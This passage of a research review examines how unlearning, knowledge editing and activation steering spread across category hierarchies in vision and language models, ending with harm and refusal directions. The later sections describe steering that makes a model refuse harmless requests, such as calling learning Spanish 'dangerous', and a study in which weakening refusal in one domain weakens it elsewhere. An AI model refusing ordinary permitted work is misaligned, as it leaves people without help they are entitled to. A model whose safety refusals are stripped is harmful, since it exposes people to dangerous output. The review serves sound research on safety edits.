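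The edit spread easily across styles. The edited model failed on 96 percent of sketched tigers and 84 percent of tigers in the other three styles. The added term encourages this spread, but plain gradient ascent on the sketches, which lacks that term, made the model fail on every tiger in every style. A model retrained without the sketches failed on only 3 percent of tigers in the other styles. A photograph and a sketch of a tiger can look very different, so the shared label probably mattered here too.

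The edit also lowered accuracy on other classes. Accuracy on lions, the class most similar to tigers, fell by 75 percent. Across all 25 remaining classes, the correlation between similarity to tigers and loss of accuracy was 0.76. At first sight, this supports the prediction that an edit affects other classes smoothly less as their similarity to the target decreases.

The correlation of 0.76 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, partly because the added term was designed to produce such a correlation. When Ahmed and colleagues switched the term off, the correlation was 0.63, and the edit removed 74 percent of the sketched tigers instead of 96 percent. Lions alone also accounted for most of the 0.76. The rank correlation, which one extreme class affects much less, was 0.44 with the term and 0.36 without it. With only 25 classes, a rank correlation of 0.36 could be due to chance.

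The effect was also lopsided, like some of the damage in image generators, and similarity can't explain the imbalance. Removing lions reduced accuracy on tigers by only 9 percent, although this edit removed lions even more thoroughly than the other edit removed tigers. Perhaps the model can still recognize a tiger by its stripes after losing most of the features tigers and lions share. In the third experiment, removing scissors reduced accuracy on pliers by 46 percent, although pliers were much more similar to scissors (0.78) than lions were to tigers (0.55).

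These results don't support a category boundary either. Lions and tigers are both big cats, and scissors and pliers are both tools, so the most affected classes were again both similar to the removed class and in the same category. Distinguishing the effect of similarity from that of category would require a comparison like the one between ostriches and bats, with similarity measured in the edited model instead of in DINOv2.

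Ahmed and colleagues left out the added term for CIFAR-10 and removed each of the ten classes in turn. The model completely lost the removed class, but the other nine kept 98.5 percent of their accuracy on average. Removing cats raised the average accuracy of the other classes from 71.0 to 72.5 percent, probably because the model could no longer mistake a dog for a cat. Removing a class can therefore help its siblings as well as harm them, since it eliminates a possible wrong answer for their images.

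### A model with room for a hierarchy

CLIP, which matches pictures with text, represents both as points in ordinary space. A related model, MERU, uses hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the center. The number of branches in a tree grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space can hold a category hierarchy with little distortion. MERU also learns a cone-shaped region for each caption and is trained to place the pictures that the caption describes inside that region.

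Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, removed dogs from both models. Their edit pushes pictures of dogs away from their captions while training the model normally on everything else. For MERU, they also developed a term that pushes pictures of dogs toward the edges of their captions' cones. They then asked each model to choose the best class name for a picture. The table shows one setting of the edit, with versions of the models that had extra training on all the data as the starting point:

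| Pictures | CLIP before | CLIP after | MERU before | MERU after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs in CIFAR-10 | 48% | 21% | 73% | 0% |
| Other CIFAR-10 classes | 59% | 59% | 56% | 50% |
| Dog breeds in a set of pets | 70% | 32% | 66% | 18% |
| Cat breeds in the same set | 75% | 75% | 75% | 70% |

The edit removed more of MERU's knowledge of dogs, but it also lowered accuracy on cats and other things. At other strengths, the edit reduced MERU's accuracy on the other CIFAR-10 classes to as low as 35 percent. Scores for breeds also fell. This looks like downward spread from "dog", but the edit may have targeted breeds directly, because its examples came from a large collection of dog pictures whose captions probably named many breeds.

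Pujol Vidal and colleagues conclude that the edit reorganized MERU's hierarchy of concepts, whereas in CLIP it only disconnected pictures from captions. If so, dogs should move toward nearby concepts, such as other animals, rather than arbitrary ones. The accuracy scores can't confirm this, because they count a dog labeled "cat" and a dog labeled "truck" as the same mistake. The two edits also used different training terms and weights, so the shape of the embedding space may not explain the difference.

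## Editing category knowledge in language models

An edit can change a language model's answer about one fact without changing its answers about what follows from that fact. If an edit makes a model classify Siamese cats as dogs, its answer to whether they bark may or may not change. Researchers call an edit's effects on other facts "ripple effects". These probably depend on how the model already extends facts from one concept to another. Researchers can test this without an edit by stating a new fact in the prompt.

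### Robins, penguins and bees

Suppose a prompt states that birds are "daxable", a made-up property. A model that relied only on category membership would extend the property to robins and penguins equally, and to nothing that isn't a bird, whereas one that relied only on similarity would favor robins over penguins and might include bees. People rely at least partly on similarity. Steven Sloman found in 1998 that they extend a new property from birds to robins more readily than to penguins, even though they agree that both are birds.

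In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) asked four small chat models such questions and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Half of the pairs consisted of a broad category and one of its members. The other half consisted of a category and a non-member, with equal numbers of the most and least similar non-members. They measured similarity in two ways, one based on how people use words and the other on people's odd-one-out choices. By the second measure, bees are closer to birds (0.92) than penguins are (0.82). Such pairs help distinguish the effect of category membership from that of similarity, as comparing ostriches with bats would.

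Category membership had a larger effect than similarity. The models gave the right answer for 79 to 90 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On average they leaned toward "yes" for members, even dissimilar ones, and toward "no" for non-members, even similar ones. The main exception was Llama 3 8B with the odd-one-out measure. Among both members and non-members, "yes" was more likely for similar pairs. Across all pairs, the probability of "yes" correlated with similarity at 0.26 to 0.42 for the word-based measure and 0.59 to 0.68 for the odd-one-out measure. The second range probably overstates similarity's own effect, because the researchers placed each broad category at the average of its members, which makes members similar to it by construction.

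The researchers then looked for the part of the models' activations that encodes the judgment "B is a kind of A". Their method learns a set of directions at one layer. To test these directions, they run the model on a related pair, such as birds and robins, and on an unrelated pair, such as birds and orchids. They then copy the activations along the learned directions from the first run into the second and leave the rest unchanged. If the directions encode the judgment, the answer for orchids should change to "yes". At the best location in each model, swaps gave the expected answer 80 to 90 percent of the time.

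The same directions did worse on dissimilar members and similar non-members. Success fell to 81–85 percent with the word-based measure and 63–67 percent with the odd-one-out measure. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that taxonomy and similarity are entangled in the models. Part of the drop may instead arise because the test scores each swap against the correct answer, and the models may get more of these pairs wrong even without a swap. But if the conclusion holds, an edit along the directions for "is a bird" would probably also disturb what the model infers about bees.

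### Learning a taxonomy and then a conflicting one

It is hard to know what a model's training data contained about real categories, so Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, invented eight entities with nonsense names and arranged them in a tree. Siblings shared six nonsense properties, other entities in the same larger branch shared four, and entities in different larger branches shared two. The researchers mixed sentences such as "bisder chubbles bragely" into the ordinary training text of partly trained Pythia and OLMo 2 models for 5,000 steps. They gave one entity an extra property that the text never mentioned for its sibling, and measured how strongly the model predicted that property for the sibling.

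The models extended the extra property to the sibling more strongly than they extended the properties of entities from other categories. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. In OLMo 2 1B, clustering the representations recovered the whole tree, as the linear theory of Saxe and colleagues would suggest. The training text never named a category, so the models could only have learned the groups from shared properties. The experiment can't separate category from similarity, because the number of shared properties determines both.

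Models trained for longer before seeing the invented facts generally extended properties more strongly. Given the same data, larger models extended them less. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize each fact so quickly that categories are of little use. The largest model they tested has 7 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in today's much larger models.

In another experiment, they trained models on one taxonomy and then on a second that regrouped the same names. The first grouping gradually faded, but the second still ended up weaker than in models that had never learned the first. The conflict may not have caused the fading, since models in the main experiment also lost the taxonomy within a few hundred steps once training on the invented sentences stopped.

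A prompt also overrode the grouping that the 1-billion-parameter models had learned when it listed enough facts that implied a different one. If a developer regroups concepts by further training, a user might be able to reverse the change for the length of a conversation.

### How an editor rewrites a fact

Further training on many sentences is a slow way to change one fact. Knowledge editors change a model's weights directly. ROME (rank-one model editing), which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the standard example. As Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, it treats one weight matrix in a middle layer as a memory that turns keys into values. The key is a vector that stands for the subject, and the value carries information about it. To make a model complete "A Siamese is a kind of" with "dog", ROME works as follows:

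1. Researchers find a suitable layer by causal tracing. They run a prompt normally, run it again with noise added to the subject's name, and then repeat the noisy run while restoring one activation at a time. The layers where restoration brings back the right answer matter most for the fact.
2. ROME records the key that reaches the matrix when the model reads the last token of "Siamese".
3. It searches for a new value that makes the model answer "dog".
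4. It changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

If W is the old matrix, W′ the new one, k the key and v the new value, the effect on any other key x is

$$W'x-Wx=\frac{k\cdot C^{-1}x}{k\cdot C^{-1}k}\,(v-Wk)$$

where C records how keys vary in ordinary text. This is nearly the same rule as for the closed-form edit to image generators, except that it measures similarity in a rescaled space. Persian cats will change with Siamese cats if their keys are alike, and the formula has no term for category or level.

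When a developer edits the members of a category one at a time, later edits can disturb unrelated facts more than early ones do, because the edited matrix becomes much more sensitive to small changes as edits accumulate. Ma and colleagues found this increase in sensitivity with ROME and two other editors.

### Turning a Siamese cat into a dog

*TAXI* (Powell, Gerych and Hartvigsen, 2024) tests whether editing a subject's category in a language model also changes the properties the model gives it. Each of the benchmark's 976 edits moves a subject to another category under the same superordinate, such as moving the Siamese from cats to dogs within animals. Most of the categories are basic-level, and the superordinates are animals, plants, foods, drinks, vehicles and instruments.

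In one example, the editor receives only the statement "A Siamese is a kind of dog". The researchers first check that the model now calls a Siamese a dog. They then ask what sound a Siamese makes and offer "bark", "chirp", "meow" and "moo". The answer should change to "bark", and the model should now say that a Siamese has puppies and likes to fetch. It should still say that a Siamese has fur and four legs, because cats and dogs share those properties.

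| | Unedited model | Fine-tuning | ROME | In-context editing | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the new category | 3% | 98% | 78% | 100% | not tested |
| Right on properties that should change | 14% | 23% | 43% | 47% | 86% |
| Right on properties that should stay | 78% | 73% | 76% | 91% | 91% |
| Right on all properties | 24% | 31% | 48% | 55% | 87% |

The first column shows Llama 2 7B before any edit, and the next two show it after two kinds of weight change. In-context editing leaves the weights unchanged and puts an instruction before each question, for example to imagine that a Siamese was a kind of dog. The last column comes from 19 people who each answered 100 questions after the same kind of instruction. Guessing would score about 25 percent on the properties.

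Fine-tuning taught the model the new sentence almost perfectly, but the model did no better than guessing on the properties that should have changed. ROME did better on those properties, even though it failed to install the new category in about a fifth of cases. If the properties stayed the same in those failed cases, about 51 percent of the relevant properties changed as they should have when the edit worked. The fine-tuning result suggests that a safety edit could stop a model from calling a machete a weapon while the model still describes it as one in every other respect.

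The human score is a fair comparison for in-context editing, because people and the model did the same task. It is a less fair comparison for ROME, because nobody can rewrite a person's belief about Siamese cats and then test the consequences.

Powell and colleagues also report that atypical subjects were easier to edit. With ROME, 45 percent of the relevant properties followed the edit for atypical subjects, compared with 40 percent for typical ones. But they chose subjects by popularity, and the typical names occur about ten times as often as the atypical ones in a large text collection. The unedited model also scored two points higher on the atypical subjects. The result shows at most a small effect of word frequency and is little evidence about typicality in Rosch's sense.

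The weight edits worked in only one direction. When the question began with the category, as in "One type of cow is a", ROME produced the edited subject 10 percent of the time and fine-tuning 5 percent. ROME scored low because its formula makes the change take effect when the model reads the subject's name, and here the name has to come last. In-context editing scored 100 percent, but Powell and colleagues suspect that the model was only repeating a name from the prompt.

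### New definitions, old members

While TAXI edits a member of a category and checks what it inherits, *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) edits the category itself. Its benchmark, ConceptEdit, covers 452 concepts with 8,767 instances. Each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's, so "publisher" might acquire the definition of a skyscraper. The researchers then test whether the edited model still classifies a known instance, such as Victoria University Press, as a publisher.

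The next table shows results for two models when both concepts came from the same broad class. MEMIT is a successor to ROME that edits several layers. "Definition" is the share of the new definition's tokens that the model predicted correctly. "Instances" is the share of instances that left the category.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: definition | Llama 2 7B: instances | Mistral 7B: definition | Mistral 7B: instances |
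|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100% | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| ROME | 92% | 33% | 96% | 11% |
| MEMIT | 91% | 31% | 95% | 17% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 89% | 4% | 90% | 0% |

The models learned the new definitions but mostly classified instances as before. The highest rate of instance change in any setting was 36 percent. The gap was clearest with fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Llama 2 wrote definitions close to the new ones for 366 concepts, more than with any other method, but it reclassified almost no instances.

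Definitions from a different broad class should have removed more instances from the category, since a publishing house fits the definition of a skyscraper much worse than the definition of a newspaper. But they made hardly any difference (35 percent instead of 33 for ROME in Llama 2), which suggests that the changes that did occur had little to do with reasoning from the new definition.

One possible explanation comes from ROME's formula, in which an edit tied to the key for "publisher" affects "Victoria University Press" only to the extent that their keys are similar. Another comes from Wang and colleagues, who found that the link between instances and concepts depended heavily on attention in the early layers, which ROME doesn't edit. The result resembles the one in image generators, where an edit to "vehicle" left cars almost unchanged. The two cases aren't quite parallel, because many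 of ConceptEdit's instances are individual things, such as one particular press, while "car" is a narrower category than "vehicle".

Wang and colleagues found that edits to concepts at the bottom of their hierarchy succeeded slightly more often than edits to concepts in the middle, and judged the gap too small to matter. But they counted an edit as a success if the model gave the new definition, and didn't report whether edits at one level spread further than edits at the other.

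TAXI and ConceptEdit are now mainly of historical interest, since both tested early editors on models from 2023 or before. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared newer editors with ROME on RippleEdits, a benchmark of related facts. For example, if an athlete changes teams, facts that depend on the team should change but the athlete's nationality shouldn't. In GPT-J, another old model, ROME updated 60 percent of the facts that should have changed and disrupted 66 percent of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which restricts its changes to protect stored knowledge, updated 67 percent and disrupted 71 percent. GLAME, which uses a knowledge graph, updated 68 percent and disrupted 54 percent. The paper's own editor computes the new values for related facts together, and improved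 on earlier methods by at least 7 percent. These results concern relations between facts in general, so they don't show whether newer editors handle categories any better.

### Moving Tokyo to France

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing an item's direct parent also updates the higher levels of the hierarchy. Moving Tokyo from Japan to China should leave it in Eastern Asia, while moving it to France should also change its region and continent.

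They steered the model's representations instead of changing its weights. For each kind of hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from an item's representation in a middle layer to its parent's representation in a later one. They ran the map backward to get one direction for "part of Japan" and another for "part of France". They subtracted the first from Tokyo's representation and added the second, then asked the model separately about the country, the region and the continent. In one successful edit, they moved Tiberias from Israel to Morocco, and the model then favored Northern Africa over Western Asia and Africa over Asia.

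The first table shows near moves, where the old and new parents have the same grandparent. The first number in each cell is the share of items whose parent changed, and the second is the share whose grandparent stayed the same.

| Near moves: parent changed / grandparent stayed | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 40% / 75% | 42% / 85% | 50% / 75% | 50% / 70% |
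| Research topics | 15% / 76% | 8% / 80% | 14% / 87% | 11% / 85% |
| People | 80% / 44% | 64% / 96% | 83% / 90% | 73% / 70% |
| Organizations | 70% / 90% | 65% / 100% | 77% / 91% | 71% / 100% |
| Organisms | 98% / 65% | 85% / 96% | 84% / 96% | 82% / 76% |

The grandparent usually stayed the same, as the tree requires, but it also stays the same when an edit fails, and steering often had no effect. Of the tests on Llama 3.1 8B that called for a change, only 35 percent succeeded, and in 86 percent of the failures the model's top answer did not change. The high figures for research topics, where the parent hardly ever changed, are therefore not evidence of a precise edit.

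Far moves are more revealing, because both the parent and the grandparent should change:

| Far moves: parent changed / grandparent changed | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 20% / 52% | 32% / 55% | 16% / 59% | 6% / 46% |
| Research topics | 0% / 13% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 23% | 0% / 15% |
| People | 12% / 88% | 4% / 71% | 10% / 80% | 0% / 57% |
| Organizations | 7% / 67% | 17% / 78% | 11% / 66% | 0% / 11% |
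| Organisms | 61% / 89% | 84% / 98% | 47% / 92% | 2% / 80% |

In all 20 cells, the grandparent changed more often than the steered parent. For people in Llama 3.1 8B, the gap is 67 points, so at least two-thirds of the edits left the model's answers inconsistent. For example, the model might favor "scientist" over "athlete" for someone while still favoring "soccer player" over "physicist". Few answers favored the new label without steering, so steering did change the answers about higher ancestors, but not by way of the parent.

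One possible explanation is that a push toward physicists moves an athlete far enough to reach the broad category of scientist, but not far enough to break a strong link to soccer. This would fit the theory of Saxe and colleagues, in which broad distinctions usually account for the most variation, but nobody has tested the theory here.

Sakata and colleagues caution that the outcomes vary by domain and model, and that they haven't shown the model rewriting a complete tree for any one item or passing a change up step by step. Some of the samples are small, with only 25 to 30 people per model. Every item in their hierarchies has a single parent, which excludes the kitchen knife, an item with more than one parent and the case where a developer most needs to know what will happen.

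The study has some indirect evidence about levels. When the researchers shared one map across all levels of a domain, steering success in Llama 3.1 8B fell only from 56 to 51 percent. Using one map for each level and sharing it across domains reduced success to 38 percent. For steering, the domain mattered more than the level. The levels were steps such as country and region or biological order and class, so the comparison doesn't show whether basic-level categories are special.

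### Predicting spread before an edit

*CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (Baser, Yildiz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple score to help developers identify which facts are at risk before they edit a model. The score, called overlap entanglement, is computed by running the model on two facts, recording the representation of each subject at one middle layer, and taking the cosine similarity. The older alternative, GradSim, compares the two facts' gradients over the whole model.

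To compare the scores, they chose 1,000 pairs of facts for each model, edited the first fact and measured how much the model's output for the second one shifted. The table gives the range of rank correlations between each score and the shift, across five editors and two measures of the shift:

| Model | Gradient similarity | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.53–0.56 | 0.75–0.92 |
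| GPT-J | 0.51–0.69 | 0.80–0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.31–0.47 | 0.70–0.88 |

Editors like ROME change a few matrices in proportion to the similarity of keys, whereas a small gradient step changes every weight and its effect depends on gradients. For these editors, a representation from a nearby layer is probably a better guide to an edit's effects than a gradient over billions of weights the editor doesn't change. The score's success is therefore good evidence for the inner-product account, at least for this family of editors.

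The correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. Baser and colleagues chose the pairs to cover a wide range of shifts, so their sample has more extreme cases than a random one would, and extreme cases are easier to rank. A large shift also doesn't mean the model's answer became wrong.

Huang and colleagues related the damage to three features of the facts around an edit. Facts that should have stayed the same were damaged more when their keys were close to the edited one, and more still when they were packed closely together. For facts that should have changed, results were best when the keys were moderately close. Very close keys could give worse results, perhaps because an editor can't easily assign different new values to nearly identical keys. Wanted spread was also greater among facts that already moved together strongly in the original model, while the link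 between this third feature and unwanted spread was weaker. Huang and colleagues stress that these patterns are all correlations.

Entanglement also affects what unlearning removes, and the direction of the effect depends on the method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that before unlearning, models most easily recalled facts with many strong connections to other facts (correlations of 0.39 to 0.51). After unlearning by gradient ascent, these facts were the least likely to survive (−0.14 to −0.25). Another method, which overrides the model's answers, weakened the original pattern but did not reverse it.

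*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) points out that earlier studies kept the model fixed and varied the data or the algorithm, so they couldn't separate the effect of entanglement from other factors. It argues for changing only how entangled the model is. According to its title, entanglement amplifies collateral damage, as the inner-product account would predict.

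An entanglement score doesn't show which spread is welcome. *RippleBench* (2025) distinguishes unavoidable spread from spread that merely reflects which things appear together in text. For example, if an edit makes a model classify Siamese cats as dogs, the model should also say that they bark. The edit need not change what the model says about Thailand, though Siamese cats and Thailand may well be entangled. A category hierarchy could help developers distinguish these cases even if it didn't predict how edits spread, because it specifies which properties an edited item should inherit.

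None of these studies used category level to predict how far an edit spreads, though it would be fairly easy to add. Researchers could edit facts about beagles, measure the shift for poodles, cats and other animals, and check whether sharing the category "dog" predicts shifts that the entanglement score doesn't.

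## Harm categories, refusal and hazardous knowledge

People find a basic level among chairs and dogs because the attributes of such things occur together. Safety edits to language models target other kinds of categories, such as fraud, weapons or harassment. If the attributes of these categories don't occur together in the same way, there may be no basic level for an edit to follow.

### Categories that serve a goal

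*Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) studied categories that people make up to serve a goal, such as things to take from one's home during a fire. That category includes children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, which have few attributes in common. The dog is much more like other mammals, most of which don't belong to the category, than like the stereo. By contrast, members of taxonomic categories, such as fruit and furniture, resemble each other more than they resemble other things.

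People agree about the typical members of goal-based categories as much as they do for taxonomic ones, but for a different reason. A typical fruit shares many attributes with other fruits. In two earlier studies of categories that cut across bundles of shared attributes, Barsalou had found no relation between typicality and family resemblance. Typicality depended instead on the category's goal, so foods with more calories were more typical of "things not to eat on a diet".

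Goal-based categories are also hard to recognize without knowing the goal. When people saw a few members and had to name the category, 12 answers typically contained almost six different ideas. When people first got a short description of the situation, 12 answers contained about two. Such a description didn't help people recognize common categories such as fruit.

With enough use, though, a goal-based category becomes familiar. Brian Ross and Barsalou found that after a week of practice, people linked items to such a category as automatically as they link apples to fruit. So a word everyone knows, like "fraud", can still name a goal-based category rather than a taxonomic one.

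Suppose a raffle gives away four of the eight items in the invented world, the beagle, robin, sedan and canoe, and each gains the feature "is a prize". In the basic-heavy world, sorting the items into prizes and everything else has a category utility of only 0.19, compared with 1.06 for animals and vehicles and 1.34 for the four basic categories. An edit to "prize" that averages its step over the four prizes lowers the beagle's score by 3.25 units, but it also lowers the poodle's by 2, although the poodle isn't a prize.

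The developer can avoid this by subtracting the average step for the other four items. The beagle's score then falls by 1.25 and the poodle's rises by 0.25, because most of what the two dogs share cancels out. An edit to a goal-based category therefore needs harmless counterexamples that closely resemble the harmful examples.

### Are weapons and fraud taxonomic?

There is good reason to consider weapons a taxonomic category. Rosch's 1975 ratings covered 60 weapons, by Misra and colleagues' count, the same number as for furniture or tools. Family resemblance also predicted typicality better for weapons than for any other category Rosch and Mervis tested, the opposite of the pattern for diet foods.

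The least typical weapons, such as feet and screwdrivers, count as weapons only when someone uses them to hurt people. The word "weapon" may therefore cover two categories. One contains things made as weapons, and guns and knives are plausible basic-level members of it. The other is defined by a goal and contains anything someone could use as a weapon. A developer worried about misuse probably cares about both, but only the first is likely to have a basic level.

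Fraud is a harder case. All kinds of fraud share an attribute, deceiving someone for gain, but a fraudulent act can resemble an honest one in nearly everything except its purpose. In *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) pair a request for a fake invoice scheme with a request for a clean invoice process. They chose the requests in each pair to be as similar as possible, so ordinary requests would differ more. Still, it's hard to imagine a similar pair for "chair".

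Researchers' lists of harms don't form tidy hierarchies either. CatQA, a list that several of these studies rely on, has 11 categories with five subcategories each. It puts weapons under illegal activity but weapon making under physical harm, and financial fraud under economic harm instead of fraud and deception. The tailored financial advice category, which includes retirement planning, is presumably there because a company may not want its model to give such advice, rather than because it resembles the other harms. Violence in images also covers dissimilar things, which is why Kil and colleagues steered blood and weaponry separately.

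### Fifty-five harms along one line

A model might still organize harms into levels, whether or not people do. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of the 55 CatQA subcategories, which include weapons, employment scams and racial hate. Each probe was trained to distinguish ten harmful prompts from ten harmless ones, and gave one direction. They then used singular value decomposition to measure how many dimensions the 55 directions take up.

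The directions could have spanned as many as 55 dimensions, but in every layer except one, a single dimension accounted for at least 95 percent of their total squared length. This makes the set of directions approximately low-rank, and it means the directions in those layers must be nearly parallel. If they were all equally long and equally similar, the cosine similarity between any two would be about 0.95.

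Low rank implies that an edit to one harm would spread very widely sideways to others. By the inner-product account, a small edit along the direction for employment scams would affect weapons about 95 percent as strongly as employment scams. The effect would extend beyond fraud or any other group, so the category level of the edited harm would hardly matter.

But there are good reasons to doubt that the harms are so alike. The harmless prompts for the probes came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. Any difference between Alpaca and the harmful prompts, such as topic or phrasing, would affect every probe and make all the directions similar. The probes were right about 90 percent of the time on prompts from the same collections but only 65 percent on other material. The words that most strongly activated the probes are also odd. Nine of the top ten for the weapon probe, including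 "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "spokesman", were also in the top ten for data theft.

Shah and colleagues also looked for an intermediate level by clustering the directions and comparing the clusters with CatQA's 11 categories. The agreement was almost exactly at chance level. This is weak evidence against an intermediate level, because the small differences between directions are noisy with ten prompts per subcategory and CatQA's grouping is very uneven.

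A single direction also did not contain everything the model encoded about a harm. When the researchers removed each probe's direction and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was still right about 87 percent of the time. Deleting the dominant direction from the model raised the number of safe answers only from 89 to 91 out of 100, while steering away from it made every answer safe at the best setting. Steering also cut the success rate of an automated attack on Llama from 94 to 50 percent, but the same attack on a second model, Qwen2 7B, succeeded every time with or without steering.

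### What a category adds to general harm

Park and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied parent and child vectors) used a better comparison. They matched each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, so that most of what the two had in common would cancel out, as in the raffle example. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one. Each of CatQA's 11 categories had 100 pairs, and another 100 came from all the categories together. They did this for Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B.

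At each layer, they averaged the activations for the harmful prompts and subtracted the average for the harmless ones. This gave a harm vector $v_c$ for each category c and a general harm vector $v_g$ from the mixed set. To find what a category adds, they removed the part that lies along the general direction:

$$\tilde v_c = v_c-(v_c\cdot\hat v_g)\,\hat v_g$$

Here $\hat v_g$ is the general vector scaled to length 1. If $\hat v_g$ is (1, 0) and the fraud vector is (3, 1), the part that remains, which they call the category residual, is (0, 1). The residual is orthogonal to general harm by construction, whereas the orthogonality of parent and child vectors is a claim about how models work.

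To test whether the residuals still carry harm, they asked each model whether a harmless request could cause harm, and added a residual to the activations for the words of the request. They counted how often the answer changed from "No" to "Certainly":

| Effect of the residual | Categories |
|---|---|
| Largest in all three models | hate, harassment and violence; adult content |
| Smaller increase | child abuse; physical harm; illegal activity; privacy violation |
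| Weak or close to none | malware and viruses; economic harm; fraud and deception; political campaigning; tailored financial advice |

This order was very similar across the models, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 between them. So a harm category can have its own warning signal in addition to the general one, and mostly the same categories have one in models from three companies.

The fraud residual carried little or no warning. Perhaps fraud is harmful because of its purpose, which the general direction already captures, so the residual contains only the topic. Hateful and sexual text may be easier to recognize from the content alone. If this guess is right, an edit along the fraud residual would mainly affect requests about invoices and tax refunds, including honest ones.

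The residuals' effects on refusal were less consistent across models. The researchers added each residual to harmless requests and counted how many the model then refused. The rank correlations between models were 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59. Adult content caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but came fifth in Llama. Within each model, the residuals that made requests look more harmful usually also caused more refusals (correlations of 0.81 to 0.94), but there were exceptions. In Qwen, the residual for hate raised the share of harmful judgments by 61 points but caused refusals only 1 percent of the time, while the residual for illegal activity raised it by 5 points and caused refusals 7 percent of the time. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, and an edit to either the harm representation or the refusal behavior may not change the other.

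These tests show what effect each direction can have, but not how much effect it has in ordinary use. The researchers scaled every residual to the same length within a model, though some may be much shorter in real prompts. They also steered Qwen more strongly because the strength used for the other two models had little effect on it. The rankings held up on a second set of 100 harmless prompts.

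### How an orthogonal direction feeds general harm

A residual is orthogonal to general harm only at the layer where the researchers measured them. Each later layer computes an update from the whole activation and adds it, so information along the residual can end up along the general harm direction, or the reverse.

Suppose the first number in a vector measures general harm and the second measures what is special about adult content. The vector (0, 1) then has no general-harm component. If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, the vector becomes (0.5, 1), and its cosine similarity with the general-harm direction rises from 0 to 0.45. A real model might do this if its earlier layers detect that a request is sexual and only later layers detect that it is harmful.

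Park and colleagues found this pattern in all three models. They added a residual at one layer and measured the similarity to general harm in later layers. Most residuals raised this similarity more than random directions did, although both were orthogonal to general harm at the starting layer. The effect grew with steering strength and was usually largest when they added the residual in the middle or later layers.

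This makes it harder to keep a safety edit narrow. An edit that strengthens only the part specific to adult content could raise general harm a few layers later and make the model more cautious about other topics. An edit that deletes general harm at one layer may leave residuals from which later layers can rebuild it. This second possibility is an inference, because the study added directions but did not delete any.

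### Similar force, different wording

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal. These included refusals of requests involving hate speech, crime or professional advice, and of requests that were incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were nearly orthogonal. The directions for safety refusals were closer to each other than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

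The directions did not have the fairly separate effects that the inner-product account predicts for directions this far apart. The researchers steered the models on a test set built so that the unsteered models refused half of the prompts they should refuse and half of the harmless ones. In Gemma, steering along any of the 11 directions raised both refusal rates above 90 percent.

Small differences in strength don't show up in numbers so close to 100 percent. At weaker settings, the effect of most directions for incomplete and impossible requests built up a little more slowly, but the trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals was about the same. The one clear exception was an older Qwen model, in which the direction for incomplete requests left both figures near 50 percent. In general, though, a developer who strengthens refusal of hate speech this way should expect the model to refuse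 harmless requests too.

The wording did change with the direction. Steering along the direction for incomplete requests made the model reply with brief expressions of confusion, while steering along the one for professional advice produced disclaimers. Using sparse autoencoders, Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that were active across all the kinds of refusal, which may explain why the directions have similarly strong effects. They also found many features that belonged to one or a few kinds and affected the topic or tone.

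Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, measured how the wording of refusals changed while the decision to refuse stayed nearly constant. They added a direction for harmful content on ten prompts that Gemma 2 9B already refused because they asked about its hidden instructions. The model still refused more than 80 percent of the time, but its use of terms such as "dangerous" and "illegal" rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. Random directions of the same strength produced about 1 to 2. On harmful prompts, adding a direction for questions about the model itself had a much smaller effect.

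In a related experiment, they strengthened features associated with harmful content and asked the model 50 harmless questions, of which it refused eight. For instance, it declined to explain how to learn Spanish because that was "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". The wording of a refusal can be misleading. Someone who read only this one might conclude that the edit had targeted dangerous languages, when it had made the model more likely to refuse in general. The prompt sets are small, however, and all from one model family.

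Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that weakening refusal in one domain can also weaken it in others, especially where the model represents the domains similarly.

### Choosing what a model should forget

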